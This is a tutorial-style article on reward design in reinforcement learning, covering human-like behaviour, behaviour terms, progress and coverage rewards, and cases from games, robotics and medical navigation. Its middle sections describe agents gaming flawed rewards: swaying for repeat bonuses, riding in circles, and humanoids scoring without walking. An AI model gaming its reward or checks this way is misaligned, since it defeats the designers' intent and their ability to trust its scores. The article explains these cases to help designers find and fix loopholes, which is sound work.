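# Rewarding human-like behaviour: hand-crafted rewards and expert feedback in reinforcement learning

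## Rewards, policies and the gap between score and behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring a larger total reward. Engineers train game-playing programs, walking robots and driving software this way. In most applications, a person has to write the formula that produces the reward, a task called reward design.

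Reward design gets harder when people care how the agent behaves as well as whether it succeeds. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* that agents trained on reward alone often complete their tasks but move in ways that make them easy to tell from people. Earlier work they cite reports jerky motion, odd navigation, and shaking and spinning on the spot.

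### An agent that searches a room

Suppose an agent has to find a set of keys in a furnished room. At each time step, the *state* describes where the agent is, which way its camera points, what is in view and which parts of the floor it has already seen. The agent then takes an *action*, which consists of a direction to walk in and an angle by which to turn the camera. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action in each state. After the action, the environment moves to a new state and the *reward function* outputs a number, the reward. If the reward is 10 when the agent reaches the keys and 0 at every other step, it is a *sparse reward*, because it is nonzero only at a rare event. A *dense reward* would be nonzero at most steps, for instance whenever the agent sees a new patch of floor. One complete search is an *episode*, which ends when the agent reaches the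 keys or after 500 steps.

Training pushes up the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches the keys at step 60 has a return of $10 \times 0.99^{59}$, about 5.53. If it needs 120 steps, the return falls to about 3.02. So the discount factor favours speed, although the reward function contains no term for it. Rooms differ and policies often involve chance, so the goal of training is to raise the average return over many episodes.

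### The reward and the designer's standard

The designer wants an agent that finds the keys in rooms it has never seen, and may also want it to search in a way that a person watching would accept. A return of 5.53 has no value to the designer in itself. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) made this distinction precise by separating the reward, which drives the agent's learning, from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole history. It defines an optimal reward as the one whose agent achieves the highest average fitness over a range of environments.

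An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why using fitness itself as the reward can fail. The agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so drinking added nothing directly. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst when the agent was hungry. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty of this kind. Those that made relief from thirst too valuable kept the agent near the water, where it ate too seldom.

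The general task is the *reward design problem*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, gives it this form:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy produced by training in environment $M$ with reward $R$, and $F$ is the designer's own score for that policy. The best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest, on average, under $F$. Singh and colleagues measured fitness over the agent's whole life, including learning, while this version scores only the policy that results from training. The formula does not include the return under $R$. A reward is judged only by the policy it produces, so testing a candidate takes a full training run.

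In the food-and-water grid, a program could compute $F$. In the room search, part of $F$ depends on people's judgement, and the designer assesses that part by watching rollouts (recorded runs of the policy). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of the same difficulty. They argued that a simple formula can roughly capture the intended behaviour, but that the resulting agent will often maximise the formula without satisfying the people who wrote it.

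### Why a high score leaves behaviour open

Suppose two policies walk to the keys in the same room, each taking 60 steps and earning a return of 5.53. The steady one keeps its camera pointing ahead, except on six steps when it turns the camera to look round furniture. The twitching one follows the same path, but its camera also swings 20 degrees to the right on every odd step and 20 degrees back on every even one. Viewers would not judge the two equally. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists rapid camera shaking and aimless spinning among the behaviours that immediately look unnatural. Yet the reward function does not penalise camera movement, so training does not discourage a twitch that arose from random exploration.

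Exact ties are rare in practice, and near-ties can be worse. If the swinging camera brings the keys into view earlier and saves a single step, the twitching policy earns 5.53 and the steady policy 5.47. The difference is only one per cent, but an efficient training algorithm will move towards the twitching policy because its reward is higher.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models (2025)* found a wide gap between score and behaviour when it compared two agents controlling a simulated human body. The agents were tested on 45 reward functions for movements such as jumping or moving forward. One used TD3, a standard training algorithm, and learned each reward from scratch. The other, FB-CPR, had already learned to stay close to about 29 hours of recorded human motion, and took on each reward without further training. TD3 earned an average return of about 250,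 and FB-CPR about 152. Fifty people who compared clips of the two nevertheless found them about equally successful, and judged FB-CPR the more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. The paper attributes this to rewards that underspecify the movement, which seems right but incomplete, because TD3 also had no human motion to learn from. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap a more carefully written reward would have closed.

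*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a more severe gap between score and behaviour. The researchers trained simulated humanoids to walk and crawl on rewards written by language models, then scored the policies with the benchmark's hand-written reward. For walking, that reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed towards one metre per second and low control effort. Of 67 policies, nine exceeded 75% of the reference score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but this matters less because the cases were not close. On this benchmark, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

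The obvious response is to make the reward depend on the agent's behaviour as well. A *task term* is a part of the reward given for getting the job done, such as the 10 for reaching the keys. A *behaviour term* rewards or penalises how the agent does it, for example by subtracting 0.05 on each step at which the camera turns. With that penalty, the twitching policy's return drops to about 3.26, while the steady policy, with its six turns, still has a return of at least 5.23.

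Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) raise a standing objection to terms of this sort in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, where they condense the advice of two standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found 13 that clearly broke this rule, with rewards for behaviour such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Such hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

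The rule still allows some behaviour terms. Knox and colleagues themselves count the passenger's experience among the things a driving reward may need to measure. If people reject a search because the camera twitches, steadiness is part of what the designer wants, and a penalty for camera turns measures it. But a bonus for keeping close to the walls, added because the designer believes good searchers do so, is a guess about method, and it may make the agent search worse in rooms where the guess is wrong.

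### Omission, exploitation and failed training

When a trained agent behaves badly, there are three different things that may have gone wrong, and they call for different repairs.

A reward may omit some aspect of behaviour, which then has no direct effect on the score. The keys-only reward, for example, omits camera movement. Knox and colleagues call this a missing attribute. In their example, a driving reward counts progress but takes no account of the passenger, so the car may accelerate hard and jerk its way to the destination.

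The agent may also exploit a bonus that the reward does contain. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 for every step on which a new floor tile comes into view, but the code counts a tile as new each time it reappears. An agent can then stand in a corner and sway its camera so that an old tile reappears at every step. Over 500 steps, that earns about 19.9. A proper search that uncovers fresh floor on each of 60 steps and then reaches the keys earns about 14.6. This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the reward as written in a way its designers did not intend. Knox and colleagues describe a common version in which the agent moves in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly and never arrives. They also object to the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking", because both imply that the agent is at fault when it has correctly maximised a flawed formula.

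Loopholes can be much harder to see than that. In one racing project that Knox and colleagues discuss, the reward was higher at the centre of the track, so the cars stayed there instead of taking the best line. To find such loopholes, they suggest changing the agent's run as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the twitching searcher under the keys-only reward, removing the camera swings leaves the return at 5.53, which points to an omission. For the swaying one, replacing the swaying with a real search lowers the return from 19.9 to 14.6, which points to a loophole. The distinction between loopholes and omissions is not always sharp. The humanoids that scored well without walking properly were exploiting a reward, but they could do so because it omitted most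 of what people mean by walking.

The remaining possibility is that the reward is fine and training has failed to find what it favours. Say the designer has added the charge for camera turns and the agent still twitches. Is the charge too small, or has the learning algorithm got stuck? Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, offers a simple way to find out, which he calls the Optimization Verification test. His example is a computer-controlled helicopter that learns to land with its engine off, and whose landings are bumpier and look less safe than a human pilot's. One takes a run by the human and a run by the agent, and asks whether the reward function gives the human run the higher score:

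$$R(T_{\text{human}}) > R(T_{\text{agent}})$$

If the run people prefer earns more reward than the trained agent's run, training has missed a higher-scoring run and the learning algorithm needs work. If it does not, the reward does not reflect people's preference, and more training will not help.

Suppose a person steers the same agent through the room to the keys along the steady path. With the penalty for camera turns, the human run scores at least 5.23 and the twitching run 3.26. The reward ranks the better run higher, so the fault lies in training. Without the penalty, both runs score 5.53, which is a fault in the reward because nothing in it would lead training to the better run.

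As Ng points out, the human run need not be the best possible one. It only has to be better than the agent's by the designer's overall standard. A person who searches calmly but takes 90 steps earns about 4.09 under the keys-only reward, well below the twitching agent's score. That result shows a fault in the reward only if the designer would accept a slower search in exchange for steadiness.

One run is also weak evidence, so Ng advises going through many errors and counting how many come from the scoring function and how many from the optimiser. If the scoring function accounts for 95% of them, even a perfect optimiser could remove only about 5%. In the Stanford lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng adds a check to make before the comparison. If a policy flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter, this suggests that the simulator is inaccurate, and the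 designer should repair it first.

The test can miss a faulty reward. If the human run scores higher than the agent's, training fell short, but the reward may still be wrong. With the faulty tile payment, for example, a poorly trained agent might wander about and collect a return of 8. The human run scores 14.6, so the designer would conclude that the agent needs better training, which may then lead it to the corner and a return of 19.9. To catch this, the designer has to look for bad runs that score well, including runs no agent has produced yet.

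*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether its humanoids' high-scoring but strange policies were a quirk of the learning algorithm. The researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a reward comparable to that of the high-scoring trained policies.

Knox and colleagues did a similar check without simulation. They compared two imaginary drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Nine of the published reward functions they examined were described in enough detail to calculate the total reward for each drive. Seven of the nine gave the drive that ends in a crash the higher score.

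## Deciding what behaviour to ask for and when to refuse an effective policy

A designer who wants more than a high success rate has to decide which successful policies to reject. The reasons for rejecting them matter for reward design because each requires a different measurement.

### Why refuse a policy that works

An agent that works with people has to make sense to them. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 241 people played Hanabi with AI agents and rated them. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and communicate only through a few hints. The team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. The evidence also suggested that agents should avoid moves a person may see as irrational, such as discarding a card that the player knows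 to be playable. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a similar difference between score and preference. The best learned agent averaged 15.8 points out of 25 with human partners and the best rule-based agent 15, yet people regarded rule-based agents as the better teammates.

An audience can stop believing in a character that moves or acts wrongly. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) built a walking robot version of Disney's animated snowman and found that rough footfalls or jitter could spoil the illusion of life. A robot that walked reliably but stamped its feet would therefore still have failed. In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) describe the same risk in video games, where a single character acting out of place breaks the fantasy.

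The Olaf robot also shows how a policy can damage hardware, which would make the policy useless even if it copied the animation perfectly. The small motors in the robot's slim, costumed neck have to hold up a large head, and they often overheated in early experiments.

Finally, a policy may violate the norms of a profession. In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players. Scientific American reported that critics considered the matches unfair. Stewards enforce the norms of motor racing, and an agent trained for the racing game Gran Turismo had to satisfy them too.

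### The case for tolerating odd behaviour

A policy that has discovered something people missed will probably look strange to them. If designers refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, they give up one of the main reasons for using reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, often made moves that seemed unthinkable to human players. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called its play "almost alien", according to MIT Technology Review. World champion Magnus Carlsen later said the program had inspired changes in his own play, according to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*. A penalty for unusual moves would have suppressed the moves he learned from.

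Copying people can also limit an agent's skill or teach it bad behaviour. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. Human data still helped, raising the agent's rating in a simplified test from 149 to 1,540. One of the 17 game developers interviewed by Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* warned from experience that copying players without safeguards can produce toxic agents.

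People are also unreliable judges of whether behaviour is human. Katayose (2016), in *Autonomous Generation of Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents using Biological Constraints*, describes a test with nine clips of a Nintendo platform game, whose players ranged from one who could barely jump to the holder of the Japanese speed record. The more expert the play, the less confident viewers were that a person was playing. Designers who insisted on human-looking behaviour would have rejected the most skilled human player in the set. Penalising behaviour can also lower performance. In the experiments in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a penalty for shaking and spinning reduced the score in nine of 14 games.

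These are good arguments, but they are strongest where nobody has to respond to the agent while it acts. A strange chess move harms no one, the result of the game tests it, and people can study it afterwards. Even within chess, though, the right behaviour depends on the use, because a learner looking for a sparring partner has other needs. Maia Chess offers nine versions of an engine that aims for the move a person would make, even when a better one exists. According to the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, its developers hoped that such an engine would be easier to learn from and play with.

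For each application, the designer needs to know whether people must predict the agent's behaviour or share space with it, and whether the task score already includes any harm the odd behaviour does. It also helps to measure how much the behaviour improves task performance, which the designer can do by training a second policy with the behaviour penalised and comparing the two on the task score alone. If a twitching camera saves the key-searching agent only one step in 60, the designer can forbid it and lose almost no performance, but if it saves 30, the designer should find out why before forbidding it.

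### Four targets that can conflict

People who ask for "natural" behaviour may mean any of four things. *Human-like* behaviour would seem to observers to be a person's. *Smooth* behaviour has no abrupt changes in movement or action. *Norm-abiding* behaviour follows the written and unwritten rules of an activity. *Comfortable* behaviour does not startle, crowd or outmatch the people who encounter it.

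An agent can meet one of these targets and miss another. *Habitat-Web* (2022) trained agents on human demonstrations of searching for objects in houses. The agents peeked into rooms, went back to check places again, and sometimes stood still and turned round to look, which is human-like but far from a smooth path. Toxic players are human but break norms. The final AlphaStar accepted limits that a professional player approved, and still played better than almost any person. Olaf's gait should be quiet and free of jitter, but it imitates a cartoon snowman rather than a person. An opponent may move smoothly yet react so fast that players find it unfair. Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) raise this problem in *Winning Isn't Everything*, drawing on their work at the games company Electronic Arts.

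Human-likeness is hard to define because children, older people, amateurs and professionals all play differently, as Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) point out in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes starting by ruling out behaviour that is clearly not human. This is easier, and it is enough for many uses.

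### Building in human limits

Human-like behaviour can also come from restricting what an agent sees and does. Fujii and colleagues introduced the term *biological constraints* for such restrictions in 2013, according to *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023). Katayose, who led the project, explains how the group applied four of them to an agent that learned to play Infinite Mario Bros., a version of Nintendo's side-scrolling game:

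- *Sensory error:* random noise blurs the positions that the agent observes.
- *Reaction delay:* the agent sees the game as it was a few hundred milliseconds earlier.
- *Fatigue:* the agent receives a negative reward for changing keys.
- *Practice and novelty:* the agent tries random actions more often in situations where it keeps failing, and less often where it rarely fails.

Only fatigue is a reward term here. For a second agent, which planned its path by search, the group represented fatigue as a ban on changing keys in very quick succession.

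Twenty people compared clips of about ten seconds and judged which looked more human. The constraints made the planning agent look significantly more human. The learning agent's score rose from 0.29 to 0.66, but the difference was not statistically significant. The raters scored the constrained learner above the human players, and some remarked that it seemed to flinch. The comparison with real players is weak evidence because the clips were so short and the raters so few.

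AlphaStar's best-known constraint is a limit on its speed, which DeepMind (2019) tightened in collaboration with the professional player Dario Wünsch. A monitoring layer between the agent and the game allows at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Because the limit is enforced by this layer rather than through the reward, the agent cannot break it even when doing so would help it win. The agent also sees the map through a movable camera and reacts with a delay of about 110 milliseconds.

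Vinyals and colleagues found that a much tighter limit on actions weakened the agent. A looser limit also weakened it, possibly because the agent spent its training refining small manoeuvres instead of learning more varied strategies. Even with a cap on actions, a fair comparison would also have to consider mouse accuracy, camera control and the difference between combat and other actions, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues.

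Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured how close such constraints bring an agent to human play. They used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and side thrusters to land a spacecraft. Their constrained agents had delays in seeing and acting, a recovery period after each action, a minimum key press of 80 milliseconds and a limited ability to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The team avoided rewards for human-like behaviour because they thought these would build in the designer's biases. Twenty newcomers, 45 constrained agents and 45 unconstrained agents played from the same ten starting positions.

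| Measure | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time with no engine firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Delay before correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

To combine 22 such measures, Simmons and colleagues used the *energy distance* between two groups of players:

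$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2E|X-Y| - E|X-X'| - E|Y-Y'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two players drawn at random from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the other. The first term measures how far apart the groups are, and the other two subtract the variation within each group. The constrained agents were closer to people (a distance of 4.12) than the unconstrained agents were (7.41), but they were still easy to tell from people, since two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart. The constraints worked well on the length and frequency of key presses, which they directly restrict. But they made idle time less human and did not bring the timing of tilt correction closer to that of people, so a designer who builds in human limits still has to measure the resulting behaviour.

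### What game developers ask for

Game studios have long had to specify behaviour as well as performance. Zhao and colleagues define *skill* as how efficiently an agent completes its task, and *style*, which they admit is vaguer, as how a player engages with the game and what makes it enjoyable. Human players have a limited range of skill and style, and a very skilful agent may fall outside it because of its computing power, memory or reaction time. An agent that explores a game to find bugs can use these superhuman abilities, but one that plays alongside customers needs a style that doesn't spoil their game. Since the studio could not measure players' enjoyment before release, it relied on designers' feedback as the best available substitute.

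In interviews by Jacob and colleagues, seven of the 17 participants stressed the importance of control. Developers also wanted behaviour that players could understand. One engineer took it as a warning sign when someone watching a video of an agent started to ask why it was doing something. But a designer said that nothing could replace playtesting by designers, because quality testers might mistake unusual but desirable behaviour for a bug.

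In Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an agent took the shortest route to a goal and dragged itself along the walls. The designer wanted the more central path a person might take, but a penalty for being near walls could push the agent too far away from them. The team concluded that people find a style easier to recognise than to put into a formula. They also let designers state the worst task performance they would accept, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds, instead of choosing an abstract ratio between task and style rewards.

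### Writing the specification

For the agent that searches a room for keys, the designer might invite three police search officers to watch rollouts. The rollouts should include failures as well as successes, and the designer should mix in some unlabelled recordings of people so that the officers don't criticise a movement merely because a machine made it. Showing each run from outside as well as through the agent's camera also helps. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which observers judged a bot's human-likeness more accurately from a third-person view.

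The designer writes down each complaint in the officers' own words before looking for a way to measure it. For "It can't hold its head still", counting *reversals*, steps on which the camera turns the opposite way from the step before, fits the complaint better than counting every turning step. The twitching agent reverses on nearly every step. People searching a room sometimes stop and look all the way round, and a full circle in one direction contains no reversals. At 20 degrees a step, that circle takes 18 steps, so the earlier penalty of 0.05 for every turning step would add up to 0.90 before discounting.

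Thresholds come from people doing the same task, preferably in the same simulated rooms and with the same controls as the agent. Suppose the officers and their colleagues record 100 searches, some with another person in the room. A threshold that 95 of the 100 searches stay within allows for ordinary variation, whereas many acceptable searches would exceed the average. If the searches come from beginners, though, the threshold will reflect beginners' habits.

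| Complaint | Measured quantity | In the human runs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It barges into people." | Collisions with a person | None | Prohibition: none |
| "It can't hold its head still." | Camera reversals per 100 steps | 10 or fewer in 95 runs | Limit: 10 |
| "It scrapes along the furniture." | Steps touching furniture | 3 or fewer in 95 runs | Limit: 3 |
| "It keeps doubling back." | Share of steps on floor already walked | Typically 20% | Preference: lower is better |

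A *prohibition* applies whatever the agent could gain by breaking it. Where possible the designer should enforce it outside the reward, as AlphaStar's monitoring layer does. A *limit* leaves behaviour alone up to a threshold and penalises only the excess. Müller and colleagues used a refined version for Olaf's neck motors, with a penalty that depends on both the temperature $T$ and its rate of change $\dot{T}$:

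$$-\left|\min\left(-\dot{T} + \gamma_T(T_{\max}-T),\,0\right)\right|$$

With $\gamma_T$ set at 0.1 per second, for example, a motor 10 degrees below its maximum temperature can warm by up to 1 degree a second without penalty. At 2 degrees below, the allowance falls to 0.2 degrees a second, and at the maximum any further warming is penalised. This encourages the policy to ease off before the motor overheats. A *preference* has no threshold, and the designer trades it off against the task. There is no reason to forbid doubling back to recheck places, since people do it too.

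Some complaints turn out to be about how well the agent does the task. If the officers say that the agent never looks behind the door, it is searching badly, and the reward for covering the room should be changed. The specification also needs a minimum standard for task performance, such as finding the keys in 95% of rooms and taking no more than 66 steps on average. Otherwise, an agent could satisfy every requirement in the table by standing still.

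Suppose a new policy starts at the far wall and works back towards the door. It meets every requirement and finds the keys in 45 steps on average, compared with 60 for the old policy, but the officers object that a search always starts at the door. The designer should ask them why. If colleagues rely on that order to know which parts of a room have been searched, the specification is missing a norm, and the designer should refuse the policy until it follows that norm. If the officers' only reason is habit, the designer should keep the policy.

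## Writing the task terms: success bonuses, progress and coverage

The specification for the room search requires the agent to find the keys in 95% of rooms. A success bonus, the sparse reward of 10 for reaching the keys, expresses that goal directly. The designer doesn't have to guess how a good search proceeds, and the agent can't collect the bonus without reaching the keys. But an untrained agent almost never reaches them.

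Such an agent acts more or less at random. If it finds the keys by chance in one episode out of 1,000, it takes about half a million steps to get one bonus. Every failed episode has a return of 0, so an episode in which the agent covered most of the room scores the same as one it spent facing a wall. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the agent at this stage as living in a "no-reward world".

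A small penalty for every step encourages speed but cannot replace the success bonus. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a uniform penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal to any other way of ending the episode. If falling down a stairwell also ended the search, an agent that fell early would score higher than one that succeeded later.

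Designers therefore keep the bonus and add dense terms that guide the agent towards it. Dense terms are harder to write than the bonus. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a window-cleaning robot, whose reward would have to cover how to hold the cloth and how hard to wipe without breaking the glass. In navigation and search, most dense terms measure distance gained or area newly covered.

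### Distance gained

*Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* (2020) trained agents to find objects with a reward of 1 for success, −0.01 for each step, −0.05 for a collision and a progress term:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = 0.1\,\big(d(s) - d(s')\big)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the length of the shortest walkable path from the agent's position to the target, and $s'$ is the state after the action. An agent that starts 8 metres away and reaches the target receives a total progress reward of 0.8, whichever route it takes, because moving a metre farther away subtracts as much reward as moving a metre closer adds.

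Without the penalty for moving away, the term can reward an agent for never reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step earns −1, each step in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than it would by riding to the goal.

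The designer also has to decide how to measure distance. Mechanical thrombectomy is a treatment for stroke in which a doctor threads a guidewire and a catheter, a thin tube, through the arteries to remove a blood clot from the brain. Robertshaw, Karstensen and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy*, simulated the early part of the journey, from an artery near the groin to the carotid arteries in the neck. Their hand-written reward was

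$$R_1 = -0.005 - 0.001\,\Delta L + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tip reaches the target} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the change in the distance from the wire's tip to the target, measured along the middle of the arteries. The team compared this with a reward inferred from 20 demonstrations and with a combination of the two, in which the inferred reward had a weight of 0.001. On new targets in the same arteries, the hand-written reward led to success in 96% of attempts, the inferred reward in 48% and the combination in 100%.

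With the inferred reward, the wire often entered a vertebral artery, which at one point runs about 10 millimetres from the carotid. Robertshaw and colleagues suspect that this reward was higher when the straight-line distance to the target was small, and took no account of the vessel walls. A tip in the wrong artery can be close to the target in a straight line but still far from it along the vessels.

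A later study, *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels* (Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), guided finer instruments further, into the brain. It also added a behaviour term that subtracted $0.01(P - 0.85)$ from the agent's reward when the force $P$ on the wire's tip exceeded 0.85 newtons. The person who recorded the demonstrations had never exceeded 0.80 newtons, so the penalty did not affect ordinary handling. Agents trained with the inferred reward alone succeeded in only 44% of attempts on the training vessels, and the team dropped that reward. They then trained agents with the remaining rewards on ten patients' vessels and tested them on those of two other patients.

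| Reward function | Success | Time when successful | Mean tip force |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written | 93% | 8.1 s | 0.29 N |
| Hand-written, with force charge | 78% | 4.5 s | 0.24 N |
| Combined | 88% | 13.6 s | 0.27 N |
| Combined, with force charge | 96% | 7.0 s | 0.24 N |

The paper recommends the combined reward with the force penalty, but its lead over the plain hand-written reward, 96% against 93%, was not statistically significant, and each figure comes from the best of many versions saved during training. The clearer result is that the force penalty lowered success by 15 percentage points with one task reward and raised it by eight with the other, so a designer can't assume that a behaviour term will have the same effect after the task terms change. The 4.5-second time should also be read cautiously, since it counts only successful attempts and some of the slow ones may have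 become failures. Even without the penalty, forces stayed at or below 1.0 newton, under the 1.5-newton rupture threshold proposed in earlier work.

### Area newly covered

Rewarding progress towards a target works poorly when the agent has to search for it. The simulator measures progress using the target's true location, which the agent doesn't have. If the agent is looking for keys that are behind the sofa, it loses reward for first checking the desk across the room, even though that is a sensible place to look.

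In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a benchmark that involves finding an object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar building. A standard agent rewarded for approaching the target succeeded in about 6% of episodes, although the same method had nearly solved navigation to known coordinates. Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration instead and raised the success rate to 24.5%. They also improved the agent's visual input and gave it extra prediction tasks, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain.

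A coverage term gives the agent a reward for adding to what it has seen or visited. In *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation* (2019) it is

$$r_{\text{coverage}} = C(M_{t+1}) - C(M_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the agent's map at step $t$ and $C$ is the area that the agent knows to be either free or blocked. A look at a familiar corner adds no area and earns nothing. For a robot that has to pass over a whole area, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning* (2024) divides the newly covered area by the most the robot could cover in one step. This keeps the term between zero and a maximum that the designer chooses.

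Robots trained on new area alone tend to leave small gaps, perhaps because a missed patch is worth little and the trip back is long. *RL-Based Coverage Path Planning for Deformable Objects on 3D Surfaces* (2026) therefore uses

$$r = \lambda_c N_{\text{new}} - \lambda_{TV}\big(V_t - V_{t-1}\big) + r_{\text{const}}$$

$N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of newly covered pixels, $r_{\text{const}}$ is a small negative reward at every step, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. $V$ is the *total variation* of the coverage map, which measures how much boundary there is between covered and uncovered ground. On a square grid, one can approximate it by counting the edges where a covered cell meets an uncovered one. Filling a one-cell hole removes four such edges, so the agent receives a reward. Pushing a single cell out from a straight front removes one edge and adds three, so the agent receives a small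 penalty. The term therefore favours compact sweeps that leave no holes.

### Scanning between the ribs

Doctors use ultrasound to check a liver tumour during and after treatment, but the ribs block the sound and cast shadows on the image. Bi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous path planning for intercostal robotic ultrasound imaging using reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to move a simulated probe so that it scans the whole tumour through the gaps between the ribs. The simulator divides the tumour into $N$ small cubes called voxels. The coverage reward at step $t$ is

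$$r_c = \frac{n_t}{N}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of target voxels scanned at that step, leaving out any that the probe has already covered. A complete scan earns 1 in total. Now suppose that voxels counted again every time they appeared, and that one probe position showed a twentieth of the tumour. The agent could hold the probe there for all 80 steps of an episode and earn 80 × 0.05 = 4, four times the reward for scanning everything.

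Bi and colleagues added terms for keeping the probe close to the tumour and for avoiding shadow:

$$r_t = \frac{n_t}{N} + \alpha_1 e^{-d_t/R_c} + \alpha_2(1 - p_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance from probe to tumour, $R_c$ is a fixed length based on the size of the rib cage, and $p_t$ is the share of the image in shadow. The agent receives a large final reward when it has scanned 95% of the tumour, and this reward is larger if the probe stayed close and the images were clear.

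An agent can collect the closeness and shadow terms repeatedly, unlike the coverage term. With the team's usual weights of 1 and 0.5, and the average distance and shadow they measured, these two terms add up to about 1.16 per step. An agent that holds the probe still in a good position therefore earns more on each step than the coverage term gives for the entire scan. The trained agents still completed 95% of small targets, in about 25 steps on average, so the final reward was evidently large enough to keep them from lingering. With a smaller final reward, the same formula could have produced an agent that never finished.

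The team also tried a stricter rule. If more than a set share of the image was in shadow, the agent received a reward of −0.1 for that step, and the voxels it scanned did not count as covered. The table shows results on tumours and rib cages not used in training.

| Shadow allowed | Success on small, medium and large targets | Clear part of the image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any amount | 88%, 94%, 76% | 58–61% |
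| Up to 20% | 95%, 92%, 81% | 92–93% |
| Up to 5% | 90%, 85%, 61% | 99% |

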